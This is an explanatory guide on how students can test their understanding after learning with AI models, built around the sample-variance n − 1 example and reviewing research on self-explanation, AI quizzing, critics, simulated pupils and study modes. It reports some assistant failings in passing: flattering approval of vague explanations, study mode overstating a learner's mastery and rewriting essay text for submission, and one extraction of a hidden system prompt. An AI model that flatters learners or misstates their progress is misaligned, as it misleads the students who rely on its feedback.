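In the next check, she goes through her recalled argument and asks "why?" at every step. The deviations add to zero because the mean is the total divided by n, so the amounts above and below it cancel. Only n − 1 deviations are free because the last has to bring the sum to zero. She then has to explain why the number of free deviations is the right thing to divide by. If she can't, she has found a gap in the assistant's explanation that she missed while reading it.

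She can see the problem in the smallest useful population, the numbers 0 and 2. Its mean and variance are both 1. If she draws two numbers and puts the first back before drawing the second, there are four equally likely samples.

| Sample | Sample mean | Variance, dividing by n | Variance, dividing by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
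| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

As with the population 0, 0, 2, dividing by n gives half the true variance on average, and dividing by n − 1 gives the full variance. The first row suggests why. When both draws are 0, the sample mean is also 0 and the sample appears to have no spread, yet each number lies 1 away from the population mean. The squared distances from a sample's own mean never add up to more than those from the population mean, so on average their sum is too small.

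The calculation doesn't show why the shortfall is always worth exactly one observation. For that she needs a line of algebra, where x̄ is the sample mean, μ the population mean and σ² the population variance:

sum of (x − μ)² = sum of (x − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

Over all possible samples, the left side averages nσ², because each of the n observations contributes σ² on average. The last term averages σ², because the mean of n independent observations has variance σ²/n. That leaves an average of (n − 1)σ² for the sum of squares around the sample mean, so dividing that sum by n − 1 gives σ² on average. She could keep asking why, for example why the variance of a mean is σ²/n, but she can sensibly stop at a result her course has already proved.

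Psychologists use the term self-explanation for explaining to oneself why a step or claim holds. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) had 24 American eighth-graders read 101 sentences about blood circulation from a biology textbook. Fourteen of them explained each sentence after reading it, and the other ten read the whole text twice. One sentence says that the septum divides the heart lengthwise into two sides. A pupil explained that the septum keeps the blood from getting mixed up, which the text had not said. That inference helps answer a later test question about why a hole in the septum would make oxygen distribution less efficient.

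Pupils who explained improved by 32 percentage points from the first test to the last, while those who read twice improved by 22. But the explainers studied for longer, an average of 2 hours and 5 minutes against 1 hour and 6 minutes. The researchers also asked the explainers 22 times what a part of the body was for, which may have prepared them for some of the test questions. Pupils could look back at the text and their notes during the final test, so it did not measure what they could do unaided.

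The meta-analysis in *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020; first published with colleagues in 2018) pools 69 comparisons with 5,917 learners. Learners who were prompted or told to explain the material to themselves did 0.55 SD better than those who were not (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65). The advantage was 0.67 SD over learners who got no extra explanation and 0.35 SD over learners who got a ready-made one. The 0.35 figure is closer to the choice a student with an assistant faces, but it comes from only six comparisons.

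Explaining takes time, and 47 of the 69 comparisons did not report whether both groups spent the same amount. The effect was 0.72 SD in the 16 where the explainers took longer and 0.41 SD in the five where the times were equal. Bisra also describes an experiment by McEldoon and colleagues in which pupils who explained mathematics problems did little better than pupils who spent the same time solving more problems. So explaining probably has a benefit beyond the extra time it takes, but a student who already has good exercises may not lose much by doing those instead.

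A student working alone also has to prompt herself. In the meta-analysis, prompts that asked learners for the meaning of a particular concept had an effect of 0.87 SD, while prompts about their own planning or performance had an effect of only 0.19 SD, which could be due to chance. She doesn't seem to need a specially written question for every paragraph. In Bisra's own online experiment with 126 people, those who got a general request to explain gave better short answers on a reading passage than those who got questions written for it, though the groups did not differ in how much they recalled.

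The main weakness of this check is that nobody marks the answer. The statistics student might decide that we divide by n − 1 because a small sample tends to miss extreme values. That sounds sensible and is partly right, but it doesn't explain why the correction is one observation rather than two. She still has to compare her reasons with a textbook. Research on the illusion of explanatory depth found that trying to explain something usually makes people rate their understanding of it lower, so a drop in confidence is not a sign that she has learned nothing.

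### Solving a changed problem

Suppose she now asks herself what to divide by if she knows the population mean. In the population of 0 and 2, both numbers are 1 away from the population mean. Each of the four samples has squared distances of 1 and 1, so dividing by n always gives the true variance, 1. Dividing by n − 1 would give 2. She doesn't need the n − 1 correction because she measured the distances from the population mean rather than the sample mean.

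A learner who remembers only "n − 1 because of degrees of freedom" may well divide by n − 1 here too, since the data are still a sample. This tests transfer, but imperfectly for this student, because the assistant mentioned the case in the original chat and she may get it right by remembering that sentence.

A problem that the chat did not cover is a safer test. For example, she could take samples from two populations with the same variance but different unknown means, add up the squared distances of each sample from its own mean, and use the combined sum to estimate the shared variance. If she applies the rule "subtract one", she will divide by the total number of observations minus 1. The right divisor is the total minus 2, because she has estimated two means and each estimate lowers the expected sum of squares by one variance. Suppose she draws two numbers with replacement from the population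 0 and 2, and two from the population 10 and 12. Each sum of squares averages 1, so together they average 2. Dividing by 4 − 2 gives 1, the correct variance, while dividing by 3 gives two thirds.

A good way for a learner to write her own test problems is to change one condition and predict, before calculating, which step of the argument will fail. But she can only change conditions she has noticed, and she may pick changes she already knows how to handle. Exercises at the end of a textbook chapter avoid both limitations because someone else chose them.

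Small changes to a problem can expose gaps in understanding. Most of the physics students in O'Brien and colleagues' study failed a problem in which the source of sound moved instead of the listener. There is also some evidence that explaining material prepares people for changed problems. In Bisra's meta-analysis, self-explanation improved scores on transfer tests by 0.53 SD across 17 comparisons, about the same as its overall effect.

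A wrong answer may come from an arithmetic slip or from something the learner forgot years ago, so she needs to find the step where she went wrong before deciding that she hasn't understood the idea. A right answer can also overstate her understanding. If she knows that a problem has been changed, she knows that the usual method may fail, and an exam won't give her that warning. She can remove the warning by shuffling changed problems among ordinary ones, much as Rohrer and Taylor mixed their volume problems.

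### Repeating the check after a delay

If the learner can do something five minutes after closing the chat, she should try it again a few days later. The second attempt shows what she has retained and gives her a better idea of what she will know in the exam.

Dunlosky and Nelson (1994), in *Does the Sensitivity of Judgments of Learning ... Depend on When the JOLs Occur?*, had 36 students learn 60 word pairs such as "ocean – tree". The students formed a mental image of both words for half of the pairs and repeated the other half aloud. On the test, they recalled 59% of the pairs they had imagined and 25% of those they had repeated. In earlier experiments, people who rated their learning of each pair straight after studying it had not noticed any difference between the two methods. When these students waited at least half a minute before rating a pair, they gave higher ratings to the pairs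 they had imagined. These delayed ratings also predicted recall more accurately than immediate ones, whichever method the students had used.

Rhodes and Tauber (2011) pooled the research on this effect. The average gamma, which measures how well people rank items in the right order, was 0.77 for delayed judgements and 0.42 for immediate ones. If there are no ties, this means that when people will remember one item and forget another, they rate the one they will remember higher about 88% of the time with delayed judgements and 71% of the time with immediate ones.

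The delay works because a word pair stays in short-term memory for some seconds after a person reads it, and anything still there seems well known. Half a minute later, the person has to fetch it from long-term memory, much as they will on the test. But Dunlosky and Nelson stress that waiting helps only when people see the first word alone, not both words. A student who scrolls back through yesterday's chat to judge how well she knows it sees the question and the answer together, so waiting a day doesn't make her judgment more accurate.

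People also judge their learning more decisively after a delay. *Judgments of Learning at Delays* reports that more than half of delayed judgements were at the ends of the scale, while immediate ones clustered in the middle, and examines whether this shift alone makes the judgements look more accurate. The shift is useful to a student deciding which topics to reread, because ratings that are all near the middle don't help her choose.

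*When Predictions Create Reality* raises a different objection to the early results. To judge a pair after a delay, people silently try to recall it. If they succeed, they rate it highly, and recalling it also makes them more likely to remember it on the test. The judgement therefore partly causes the result it predicts. This is a problem for researchers who want to measure self-knowledge, but a learner still benefits as long as she goes back to the items she failed to recall.

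A learner who only rates how well she knows the material may not recall much of it. *The effect of delayed judgments of learning on retention* (2021) reports mixed evidence on whether making these ratings after a delay improves memory, and suggests that people don't always make a full attempt to recall the answer before they rate themselves. Writing the answer down makes it harder to stop recalling partway through.

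Whole texts are harder to judge than word pairs. In *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*, Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003) gave 66 students six texts of more than 1,100 words each, on subjects such as intelligence tests and naval warfare. One group wrote five keywords for each text right after reading it, another did so after reading all six, and a third wrote none. Everyone then rated how well they understood each text, took a test, chose which texts to reread, and took a longer test.

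The students who wrote keywords after a delay judged much better than the other two groups which texts they had understood. All three groups rated their understanding after reading all six texts, so waiting alone did not make the ratings accurate. The students who wrote delayed keywords were also more likely to reread the texts they had understood least, and they did best on the second test. The three groups had scored about the same on the first test, so writing the keywords had not taught these students much. Their later advantage probably came from choosing better what to reread.

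The delay in this experiment lasted only as long as it took to read the other texts, so a student who reads several sections in an evening could do the same. But the benefit isn't certain. In a later experiment with 213 undergraduates, those who wrote keywords after a delay overestimated their learning less than those who wrote them at once, but did not use their rereading time any better.

A delayed check can also mislead. A learner who asks herself the same question each time may remember its answer and little else, so a changed problem is better for the second attempt. Success after two days also doesn't guarantee success after two months. The students who had recalled a passage once could remember 68% of it after two days, but only 56% after seven.

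### Attempting before asking

The student could also try to explain the topic before she opens the assistant, since the attempt might show her what to ask. Lepennetier, Fleury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generative AI-Assisted Learning*. They expected a short self-explanation task to improve learning and reduce the gap between how much students thought they knew and how much they did, but the result went against this expectation.

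Students of mechanical engineering and computer science learned how wind turbines work in one of three ways. One group read an 18-page PDF, another learned through a conversation with an AI model, and the third did the self-explanation task before having the conversation. The third group did worse on transfer questions than both other groups, especially among students who knew little about the subject. The way students studied had no effect on the gap between what they thought they knew and their scores on transfer questions, and there was only a weak trend on questions about remembered facts.

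The most likely reason is that these students had to explain turbines before they had studied anything, whereas the eighth-graders who read about the heart explained sentences they had just read. A student new to the subject can only guess, and might say that the wind simply pushes the blades round, when the blades of most modern turbines work mainly by lift, like an aircraft's wings. The student may then ask the assistant questions that build on this idea, and the assistant may not correct an assumption that is never stated. This would explain why students who knew little lost the most.

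Students who had written an explanation may instead have asked only about the points in it, and so missed parts of the topic that a PDF would have covered. Writing the explanation may also have tired them or made them less interested in the conversation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because no group explained first and then read the PDF. The researchers also hadn't predicted the harm, so the experiment should be repeated before students take it as a general warning.

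Attempting a problem first has helped in other research. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues on SAT problems, GPT-4's explanations helped most when people had tried the problem first. Those people had studied the mathematics at school, so they could make a real attempt, and a correct explanation followed immediately. Bisra describes a similar pattern in a 2012 study by Cho and Jonassen. Learners did equally well whether they explained the material themselves or received an explanation, and did better when researchers prompted them to compare the two.

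But receiving an explanation sometimes works better than writing one. In an experiment by de Koning and colleagues that Bisra also cites, learners who received explanations did as well on retention and transfer as learners who wrote their own, and better on inference questions. Research on unguided discovery learning also suggests caution about leaving learners to work out explanations alone.

How much a student already knows therefore seems the best guide to whether she should try first. If the topic is new, she can read a page of the textbook or ask for a short overview, close it, and then explain what she has read. The turbine experiment did not test that order. If she has the background, trying for even a few minutes can improve her question. The statistics student knew what a mean and a variance were before she asked about n − 1. She could have drawn the four samples from 0 and 2, found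 that their variances averaged 0.5 instead of the 1 she expected, and asked the assistant why dividing by n gives half the right answer. That question would have been harder to answer with just the phrase "degrees of freedom".

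## Using the assistant as examiner, critic or pupil

A student who tests herself without the assistant has to write her own questions and mark her own answers. She will rarely ask about a point she has never noticed, and she may accept an answer that a teacher would question. An assistant can do both jobs while she does the explaining. As an examiner, it asks questions and withholds the answers until she has replied. As a critic, it looks for errors in an account she has written. As a pupil, it asks her to teach it the topic.

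Students and teachers already use assistants in these ways, and several have published their prompts. Their accounts are useful for seeing what goes wrong in practice, but they can't show whether the methods improve learning. The experiments that could test this are mostly small.

### Questions first, answers later

Suppose the statistics student wants an examiner for n − 1 a few days after her chat. She puts her notes away, opens a new conversation so that the old explanation isn't on the screen, and sends this request:

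"Ask me three questions, one at a time, about why the sample variance divides by n − 1. I want to write full answers, so don't make them multiple choice. After each answer, tell me which step is missing without supplying it, and let me try again before you show me your answer."

The learner answers from memory, so the exchange is also retrieval practice. If she writes only "degrees of freedom", a good examiner asks what is free and why that number is the right divisor. She tries again, reads the full answer, and saves any question she missed for another attempt later in the week.

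Harvard University's *Learn effectively from AI*, a guide for physicists, has a similar quiz for someone learning how scientists detected a gravitational wave in noisy data. The learner gives the formula from memory, explains why the noise appears where it does in the formula, and then predicts what happens when the conditions change. For the sample variance, a prediction question might be how much the n − 1 correction matters with 5 observations and with 500. A student who remembers only the phrase "degrees of freedom" could not work out that dividing by n gives, on average, 80% of the true variance with 5 observations and 99.8% with 500.

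Some published prompts undermine the quiz they ask for. The sample prompt in OpenAI's *Learn Difficult Concepts* (2026) asks ChatGPT to explain a topic, give two examples and set three short questions, with the answers at the end. All of this arrives in one reply, so the student can look at the explanation or the answers during the quiz. One of the guide's suggested follow-ups solves this problem by telling ChatGPT to ask the questions one at a time and wait.

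Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, holds back the explanation in a different way. In an April interview, Newcomer Pod's *Amanda Askell on AI Consciousness, Claude & Silicon Valley’s Biggest Fear* (2026), she described asking a model for a parable about a graduate-level concept that becomes clear only near the end, followed by a plain explanation. She enjoys and remembers the stories, though not always the terms that go with them. Her prompt doesn't ask the reader to do anything, but a student could have the assistant stop before the explanation, then write down their own guess at the concept.

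In *An LLM-backed "socratic tutor" to replace reading responses* (2026), a college teacher describes a bot that asks students open-ended questions about an assigned text and passes them once they show they understand it. Students liked the first trial, but the post gives no results on what they learned.

### The quality of AI-written questions

Most experiments on AI examiners use multiple-choice quizzes. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (An, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of such quizzes with about 60 undergraduates in two data science courses in spring 2025. For one week, lecturers paused every 10 to 15 minutes for questions written mainly by Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash. A week later, students averaged 89% on a quiz about those lectures. The courses then had a week without practice questions, and students averaged 73% on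 the next quiz.

The benefit may be smaller than the 16-point gap, because the two quizzes covered different material and the lectures without practice came later in the course, when the topics may have been harder. An and colleagues also did not compare the AI's questions with a teacher's.

An instructor had also checked every question before the students saw it. To get five good questions, An and colleagues usually had to generate at least 15, and they found that about two thirds did not meet their objectives. Their rejected examples include these:

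| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The question contains the answer | Which data-processing engine does the section "What is Spark?" describe? | The student copies "Spark" |
| The wording matches the answer | Which property returns the shape of an array? (Answer: "shape") | The student matches the words |
| The right option stands out | One option runs to several lines and the others to a few words | The student picks the longest |
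| No option is right | Four wrong results for selecting part of a table | A student who works it out correctly finds no match |
| Two options are right | "Log likelihood" and "cross-entropy" as the cost function of a standard model | A student may lose the mark for a right answer |

A student who asks for questions with written answers avoids the clues that multiple-choice options can give. Wrong answer keys are harder to avoid, because she may not know enough to notice them, and even people who know the subject can miss them. An and colleagues' introduction includes a sample question on averaging the columns of a data table in which two of the four options, data.mean() and data.mean(axis=0), do the same thing. If the key contradicts an answer she can defend, she should look the point up before changing her mind.

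AI-written questions can also be too easy. An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, used 311 questions written by GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in lectures. About 70% of the questions were answered correctly by every student who tried them. The models' labels of easy, medium or hard barely correlated with how many students got a question wrong (0.06, where 1 is a perfect match). Questions labelled hard were longer and contained numbers more often. With so few wrong answers, even accurate labels would have been difficult to confirm. Still, a student who gets full marks on a "hard" quiz should not take the label as evidence that she is ready for the exam.

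In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), students scored almost 9% lower on questions that ChatGPT had helped to write than on their instructor's own, and could not tell which were which. The AI's questions may have been more difficult, or students may have been used to the instructor's style. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) used a more careful method, in which a language model repeatedly criticised and revised its questions. In a trial with nearly 1,700 students in 91 American college classes, these questions performed about as well as ones that experts had written for standardised exams. A student can copy part of this method by asking the assistant to draft ten questions, look for faults in them and use only the best three.

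An assistant can also teach between questions. In *StudentBench* (2026), students took a practice test for the GRE, a US exam for graduate school admission. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and took a second test with different questions. The AI tutors wrote their own practice problems and answer keys, and their students gained as much as those with human tutors. Students took the second test straight after the session, so the study didn't measure retention. It also didn't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the teaching.

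### When the student knows too little to answer

An examiner is little use to someone who hasn't learned the material yet. In *How I Would Go About Learning an Arbitrary Subject*, Skycak describes using GPT-4o as a biology tutor. It began with diagnostic questions that felt like essay prompts. After announcing that this stage was over, it kept asking questions without teaching him anything. For example, it had told him that ribosomes assemble proteins, but he didn't know what a ribosome was. He had to tell it that he needed new information as well as questions.

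Once it started teaching, the questions became too easy. Some were true-or-false questions about facts he wanted to practise recalling, and he could answer others by copying the sentence above. He spent about 10 minutes of his first 25-to-30-minute session on corrections, and most of the second. The third went well after he put all his earlier corrections into the opening prompt.

Skycak thinks most students could not do this, because he was relying on his own knowledge of how people learn. He works for Math Academy, which sells an adaptive learning system, so he has an interest in saying that such systems work better than a chatbot. His account is still good evidence that a general assistant can keep asking questions long after they stop being useful.

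In *Learning with LLMs*, the researcher John Wu describes a prompt that tells Gemini to have him explain a concept and then ask him probing questions about it. He recommends this kind of testing once a learner is somewhat familiar with the topic. Before that, he thinks learners need repeated exposure to the basic ideas and may have to memorise some of them.

A beginner can tell the assistant what to do when she gets stuck: "If I can't answer after two tries, teach me the missing idea in a few sentences and give an example. Then ask me about a different example." The different example stops her from copying the explanation. If she needs this help after nearly every question, she should go back to the textbook.

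### ProofPaths: an interview about the student's own solution

An examiner can also ask about work the student has already done. *ProofPaths* (Hariri and Chaudhary, 2026) describes a system that interviews students about the solutions they hand in. A correct solution may have come from an AI assistant, so the interview is meant to show whether the student understands it. Teaching assistants can hold such interviews, but the paper cites a course that needed three of them for every 30 students and found this unsustainable.

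The system first divides the solution into as many as 24 numbered excerpts. A language model chooses an excerpt and asks the student to justify it in a typed answer. The model gives feedback, labels the answer as understood, partially understood or not understood, and uses it to choose the next question. It can't return to an excerpt until it has used all the others. Three other AI agents grade the solution separately, read one another's reviews and revise their scores. The middle score becomes the grade. Instructors can read the interview and change the grade.

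Hariri and Chaudhary wrote an example of what an interview could reveal. A student fits a formula with two inputs to some data, correctly calculates the best weights as 2/3 and 5/3, and writes that no other weights are as good because the inputs are independent. Asked why there is only one solution, he says that every problem of this type has exactly one. The interviewer asks what would happen if the first input appeared twice. He sees that the weight of 2/3 could go on either copy, so there would be more than one best solution. His first answer showed that he hadn't understood the reason he had correctly written down.

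Hariri and Chaudhary evaluated the software that controls the interviews and grades by running nine checks, without students. They used an invented algebra solution and scripted replies in place of a live model. The software followed its rules in all nine checks. For example, it rejected a question that cited a nonexistent excerpt. But it accepted a question unrelated to the excerpt it cited, because the rules check only the excerpt's number. It also accepted a review in which the scores for individual criteria were inconsistent with the overall score.

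The checks therefore show that the software works as designed, but not that its questions are good or that students learn from them. Nobody has yet compared the labels for students' understanding with teachers' judgements. The interviewer also doesn't receive the instructor's solution, so it judges the answers from its own knowledge.

A student can try the same idea in an ordinary chat, with a request such as "Here is my solution. Quote one step and ask me why it holds. When I've answered, change one condition and ask whether the step still works." This is especially useful for a solution that an assistant helped her write.

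### Finding errors in a written explanation

To use the assistant as a critic, the student has to write something first. She closes the chat, explains n − 1 in a paragraph, and pastes it into a new conversation with this request:

"Find the first step in this explanation that is wrong or that I haven't justified. Quote it and tell me what the problem is. Don't correct it, and don't comment on the rest."

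She corrects the step herself and sends the new version. When the assistant finds nothing more to criticise, she compares her explanation with the textbook.

A learner should ask the assistant where a mistake is, not for a correction, because fixing it seems to teach more than reading about it. The best evidence is an experiment by Asher and colleagues that used a fence problem. People whose tutor asked questions did better on similar problems than people who read explanations. For example, someone who forgot to subtract a 10-foot gate would have to get from 2x + 2y = 500 to 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 by answering questions about the side with the gate.

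Reading about their own mistake did not teach people detectably more than reading a general explanation. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the tutor's questions would not teach more either, but they did. The extra practice time may explain some of that gain. An equation is easier to mark than a paragraph, so the result may not carry over fully to written explanations.

An assistant acting as critic may also praise a vague account. It might call her earlier idea, that small samples tend to miss extreme values, a great intuition. Many suggested prompts make such praise more likely. *How to Check and Refine your Understanding with a Generative AI Tool*, by Sebastian Thomas, a student at Northeastern University, suggests giving the assistant an explanation and asking "Am I on the right track?" Thomas also warns that assistants sometimes agree with wrong answers and advises students to ask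 the assistant to challenge them. Wu likewise tells learners not to let "hollow AI validation" make them more confident.

A more specific question leaves less room for praise. She could ask, "Which sentence of mine explains why the divisor is n − 1 and not n − 2?" The assistant has to quote a sentence or say there isn't one. If it quotes the sentence about extreme values, she can see that this doesn't answer the question.

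The assistant may also find fault with a correct explanation, as many models did with correct truss solutions when a student insisted that the solutions were wrong. If the learner doubts a criticism, she can ask for a small numerical example in which her step fails and check it by hand, as she did with the population of 0 and 2.

### Teaching a simulated pupil

People taught computer programs long before chatbots. In a system called Betty's Brain, students taught a virtual pupil by drawing a map of how ideas connect. With a general assistant, the statistics student can simply explain the topic in words:

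"Play a first-year student who understands averages but has never heard of variance. I'll teach you why we divide by n − 1. Use only what I tell you, and ask about anything I skip. Then work out the variance of 2, 4 and 9 by following my instructions exactly."

The final problem is the most useful because it can reveal something she forgot to say. If she told the pupil to add up the distances from the mean and divide by n − 1, it should add −3, −1 and 4, get zero, and ask how the variance can be zero when the numbers differ. She would then realise she had forgotten to square the distances. Their squares add up to 26, so the variance is 13.

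This works only if the assistant follows her instructions. A model that has learned the formula from its training data may square the distances anyway, answer 13, and hide the gap in her explanation. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this drift from novice to expert, a particular risk when only a prompt tells the model to act as a beginner. The pupil can also give the answer away in its questions, for example by asking, "So is that because the last deviation depends on the others?" She may agree and think she explained it herself.

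One small experiment found that learners remembered more after teaching a simulated pupil. In *Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (Uchida, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026), ten university students studied English words and idioms they had got wrong on a test. They corrected sentences that misused the words and, in one condition, also explained their corrections for three minutes to GPT-4o, which acted as a beginner and asked questions. They took multiple-choice tests immediately, three days later and seven days later, each covering different words. Their scores were generally better for the words they had taught, especially on the two later tests.

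But one student scored 60 percentage points lower on a test after using the AI pupil, and said using it was stressful. Several noticed that it kept asking the same questions. With only ten people, a few unusual results could change the overall finding. The experiment also doesn't show whether the AI pupil's questions helped or whether the students would have learned as much by explaining the words to themselves.

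Arun, Vader and colleagues (2025), in *Chrysalis*, compared teaching an AI with being taught by one. They asked 36 computer science students to teach one topic from their course to a GPT-4o pupil and then study another with a GPT-4o tutor, for at least 25 minutes each. The typical score on a ten-question quiz afterwards was 10 out of 10 for both topics, so the quizzes were too easy to show a difference. Arun and colleagues cite three other studies in which people who taught an AI pupil learned more than a comparison group.

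The conversations did differ. Students typically wrote 26 words per message when teaching and 9 when being tutored, and about twice as many words overall. This suggests that teaching makes learners explain more. But students showed awareness of the limits of their knowledge, for example by admitting uncertainty, in about 10% of their messages when teaching and 24% when being tutored, according to GPT-4o's classification. Students may be reluctant to say they aren't sure when they are playing the teacher.

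The AI pupil in this experiment had instructions to learn exactly what the student taught it and never to teach the student. This way, the student does the explaining, but the pupil may accept a false lesson without objecting. After the lesson, the student should therefore ask the assistant to stop playing the pupil and list anything wrong or incomplete in what she taught it.

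## Study modes, hints and reminders built into assistants

A student who wants the assistant to test her has to write the prompt, remember to use it and correct the assistant when it stops following it. Many students won't do this when a problem set is due in the morning. The assistant's developer can write such instructions once and apply them to everyone, so an assistant's default behaviour may affect more students than any advice about prompts.

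A general model tends to answer in full unless someone tells it not to. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) report that, while they were building an assistant for practising fractions, the model tended to give complete answers even to messages that had not asked for them. They wrote system instructions, the text a model receives before the user's first message, telling it to guide people first and give the full answer only on explicit request. They tested the instructions on 55 invented messages and revised them until the assistant behaved as intended in three complete runs.

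A developer can also train the model differently or change the interface around the chat. For example, a button marked "Check my attempt" beside an exercise makes it as easy to ask for a check as for a solution.

### Study modes in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025 to help students work through problems step by step instead of just getting an answer (OpenAI, *Introducing study mode*, 2025). It uses the same models as ordinary ChatGPT, with extra system instructions written with teachers, scientists and specialists in teaching. These instructions tell the model to make students take part, avoid overloading them, prompt them to reflect on their own understanding, encourage curiosity and give feedback they can act on. Willison (2025), a software developer, got ChatGPT to reveal what appears to be the full text, so a student could paste much the same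 instructions into another assistant.

OpenAI built study mode with instructions rather than training because it could change instructions quickly in response to students' feedback. It accepted that the mode would make mistakes and behave inconsistently across conversations, and planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

Maier and colleagues note that Anthropic's learning mode for Claude and Google's Guided Learning for Gemini also use guiding questions and support the student's own reasoning. If the statistics student asked any of the three why the sample variance divides by n − 1, she might first have to say what the deviations from the mean add up to.

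Students can easily leave study mode. According to OpenAI's help page *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, a student on the web turns it on by typing "@study" and turns it off by deleting the label with Backspace. Study mode is unavailable in temporary chats, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT. Even with it on, ChatGPT sometimes gives a direct answer, and OpenAI advises students to ask for hints instead. A university can require study mode in some versions of ChatGPT for education, but the requirement does not cover projects or custom versions, and a student can always open a different assistant.

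Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users in a teenage version of ChatGPT if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Parents or teenagers can set "study hours" during which new chats start in study mode. 9to5Mac reports that homework reminders also steer teenagers towards study mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut on an assignment. OpenAI added more flashcards and quizzes in October, according to *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. None of these announcements reports a test of whether the reminders improve learning.

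A college writing teacher tested study mode for Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) and found that it worked best on narrow questions. When he deliberately wrote 0.000084 as 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, it caught the mistake and took him through the steps to the correct exponent, −5. On photosynthesis, it asked questions too basic for the high-school test he said he was preparing for. On calculus, it sent the equivalent of two pages of dense text. In several sessions it implied that he had mastered material when he clearly had not, which is the same excessive agreeableness that makes assistants approve wrong explanations.

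It did worst with an essay on social media. It said it would not write the essay for him, but then listed arguments for him to choose from and supplied a thesis statement with three blanks. When he submitted an opening paragraph, it criticised the paragraph fairly, then rewrote it as an "example" that a student could hand in. This is one person's experience with one product, but it shows that a mode instructed not to do a student's work can still do most of it. He got better results by telling it to slow down and make sure he understood, which a beginner might not think to do.

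### OpenAI's trial of study mode

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the company's randomised experiment on study mode. In 2025, more than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with Google's AI summaries turned off. The other two groups used different versions of study mode and swapped versions between subjects. The students had taken quizzes beforehand, so OpenAI could adjust for what they already knew.

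In microeconomics, the students with study mode scored about 15% higher than those without AI. This is a relative difference, so if the group without AI had averaged 60, the study-mode group would have averaged about 69. In neuroscience, the study-mode students also did somewhat better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Technical problems affected how long some of them studied for that exam.

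OpenAI compared everyone who was offered study mode with everyone who was not. Sessions nominally lasted 40 minutes, but some students used the mode far less than others. Including all of them is the right way to estimate the effect of a university offering the tool, but it probably understates the benefit to a student who uses it throughout. The exams came soon after the study sessions, so the results provide little evidence about retention.

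A bigger gap in the design is that no group used ordinary ChatGPT. The trial can therefore show that study mode beat web search in one subject, but not that its questions and hints helped. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students using ordinary ChatGPT also beat a web group, by about 13% in the same relative terms. The tests and students differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but their similarity is a reason not to credit the whole 15% to study mode.

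OpenAI ran this trial on its own product, published the results before finishing its analysis, and does not name the model. It is now working with the University of Tartu and Stanford University to study nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. The study will also track whether students persist with hard problems and how well they monitor their own learning, neither of which a single exam can measure.

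### Telling learners how they have used the assistant

A developer can also let the assistant answer freely, while telling learners how their requests affect their practice. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 704 British adults (average age 39). Some of these researchers had earlier pooled the studies of AI in programming courses.

The researchers randomly assigned people to practise fractions without AI or with an assistant based on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The assistant gave guidance by default and complete answers only on request. Everyone read a short review of the rules, solved ten practice problems and saw the correct solution after each one. They then took a six-question test without AI on new fractions that needed the same operations. The design did not equalise the time people spent on the problems.

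Some people who had the assistant also received feedback after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding on later problems. A bar showed how much of the work they had done themselves, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The feedback never included advice on how much help to request next.

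Other people earned points based on how much help they requested. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they used no AI or asked only for guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. One group received both the feedback and the points scheme.

| Group | People | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Practice score | Unaided test score |
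|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 68% | 65% |
| Assistant only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

The figures for requests and practice leave out the first problem, because the feedback and points could not affect it.

Feedback roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for the full answer to a problem (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00). It raised the odds of answering a test question correctly by about half (odds ratio 1.51, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.33). Someone who would otherwise get 60% of the test questions right would get about 69% right with that increase.

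The average gain was smaller than the odds ratios might make it seem. The two groups with feedback asked for full answers on about 11.5% of problems, compared with about 16.5% for the two groups that had the assistant without feedback. They scored about 65.5% on the test, compared with 60%, a difference of a third of a question on a six-question test. The odds ratios look larger because they describe the change for an individual. Many people in the experiment almost never asked for answers or got nearly everything right, so a change in their odds could hardly affect their results.

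The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. Maier and colleagues preregistered one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the expected direction, and got p-values of 0.026 and 0.030. With the more usual two-sided test, both would be just above 0.05. The result is promising and came from a carefully planned experiment, but another team should repeat it before companies build on it.

The groups with feedback scored 67% and 64%, about the same as the 65% scored by the group that practised without AI. The group with only the assistant scored 62%, but that shortfall could easily be due to chance, so the experiment found no clear harm from the assistant that the feedback could have undone.

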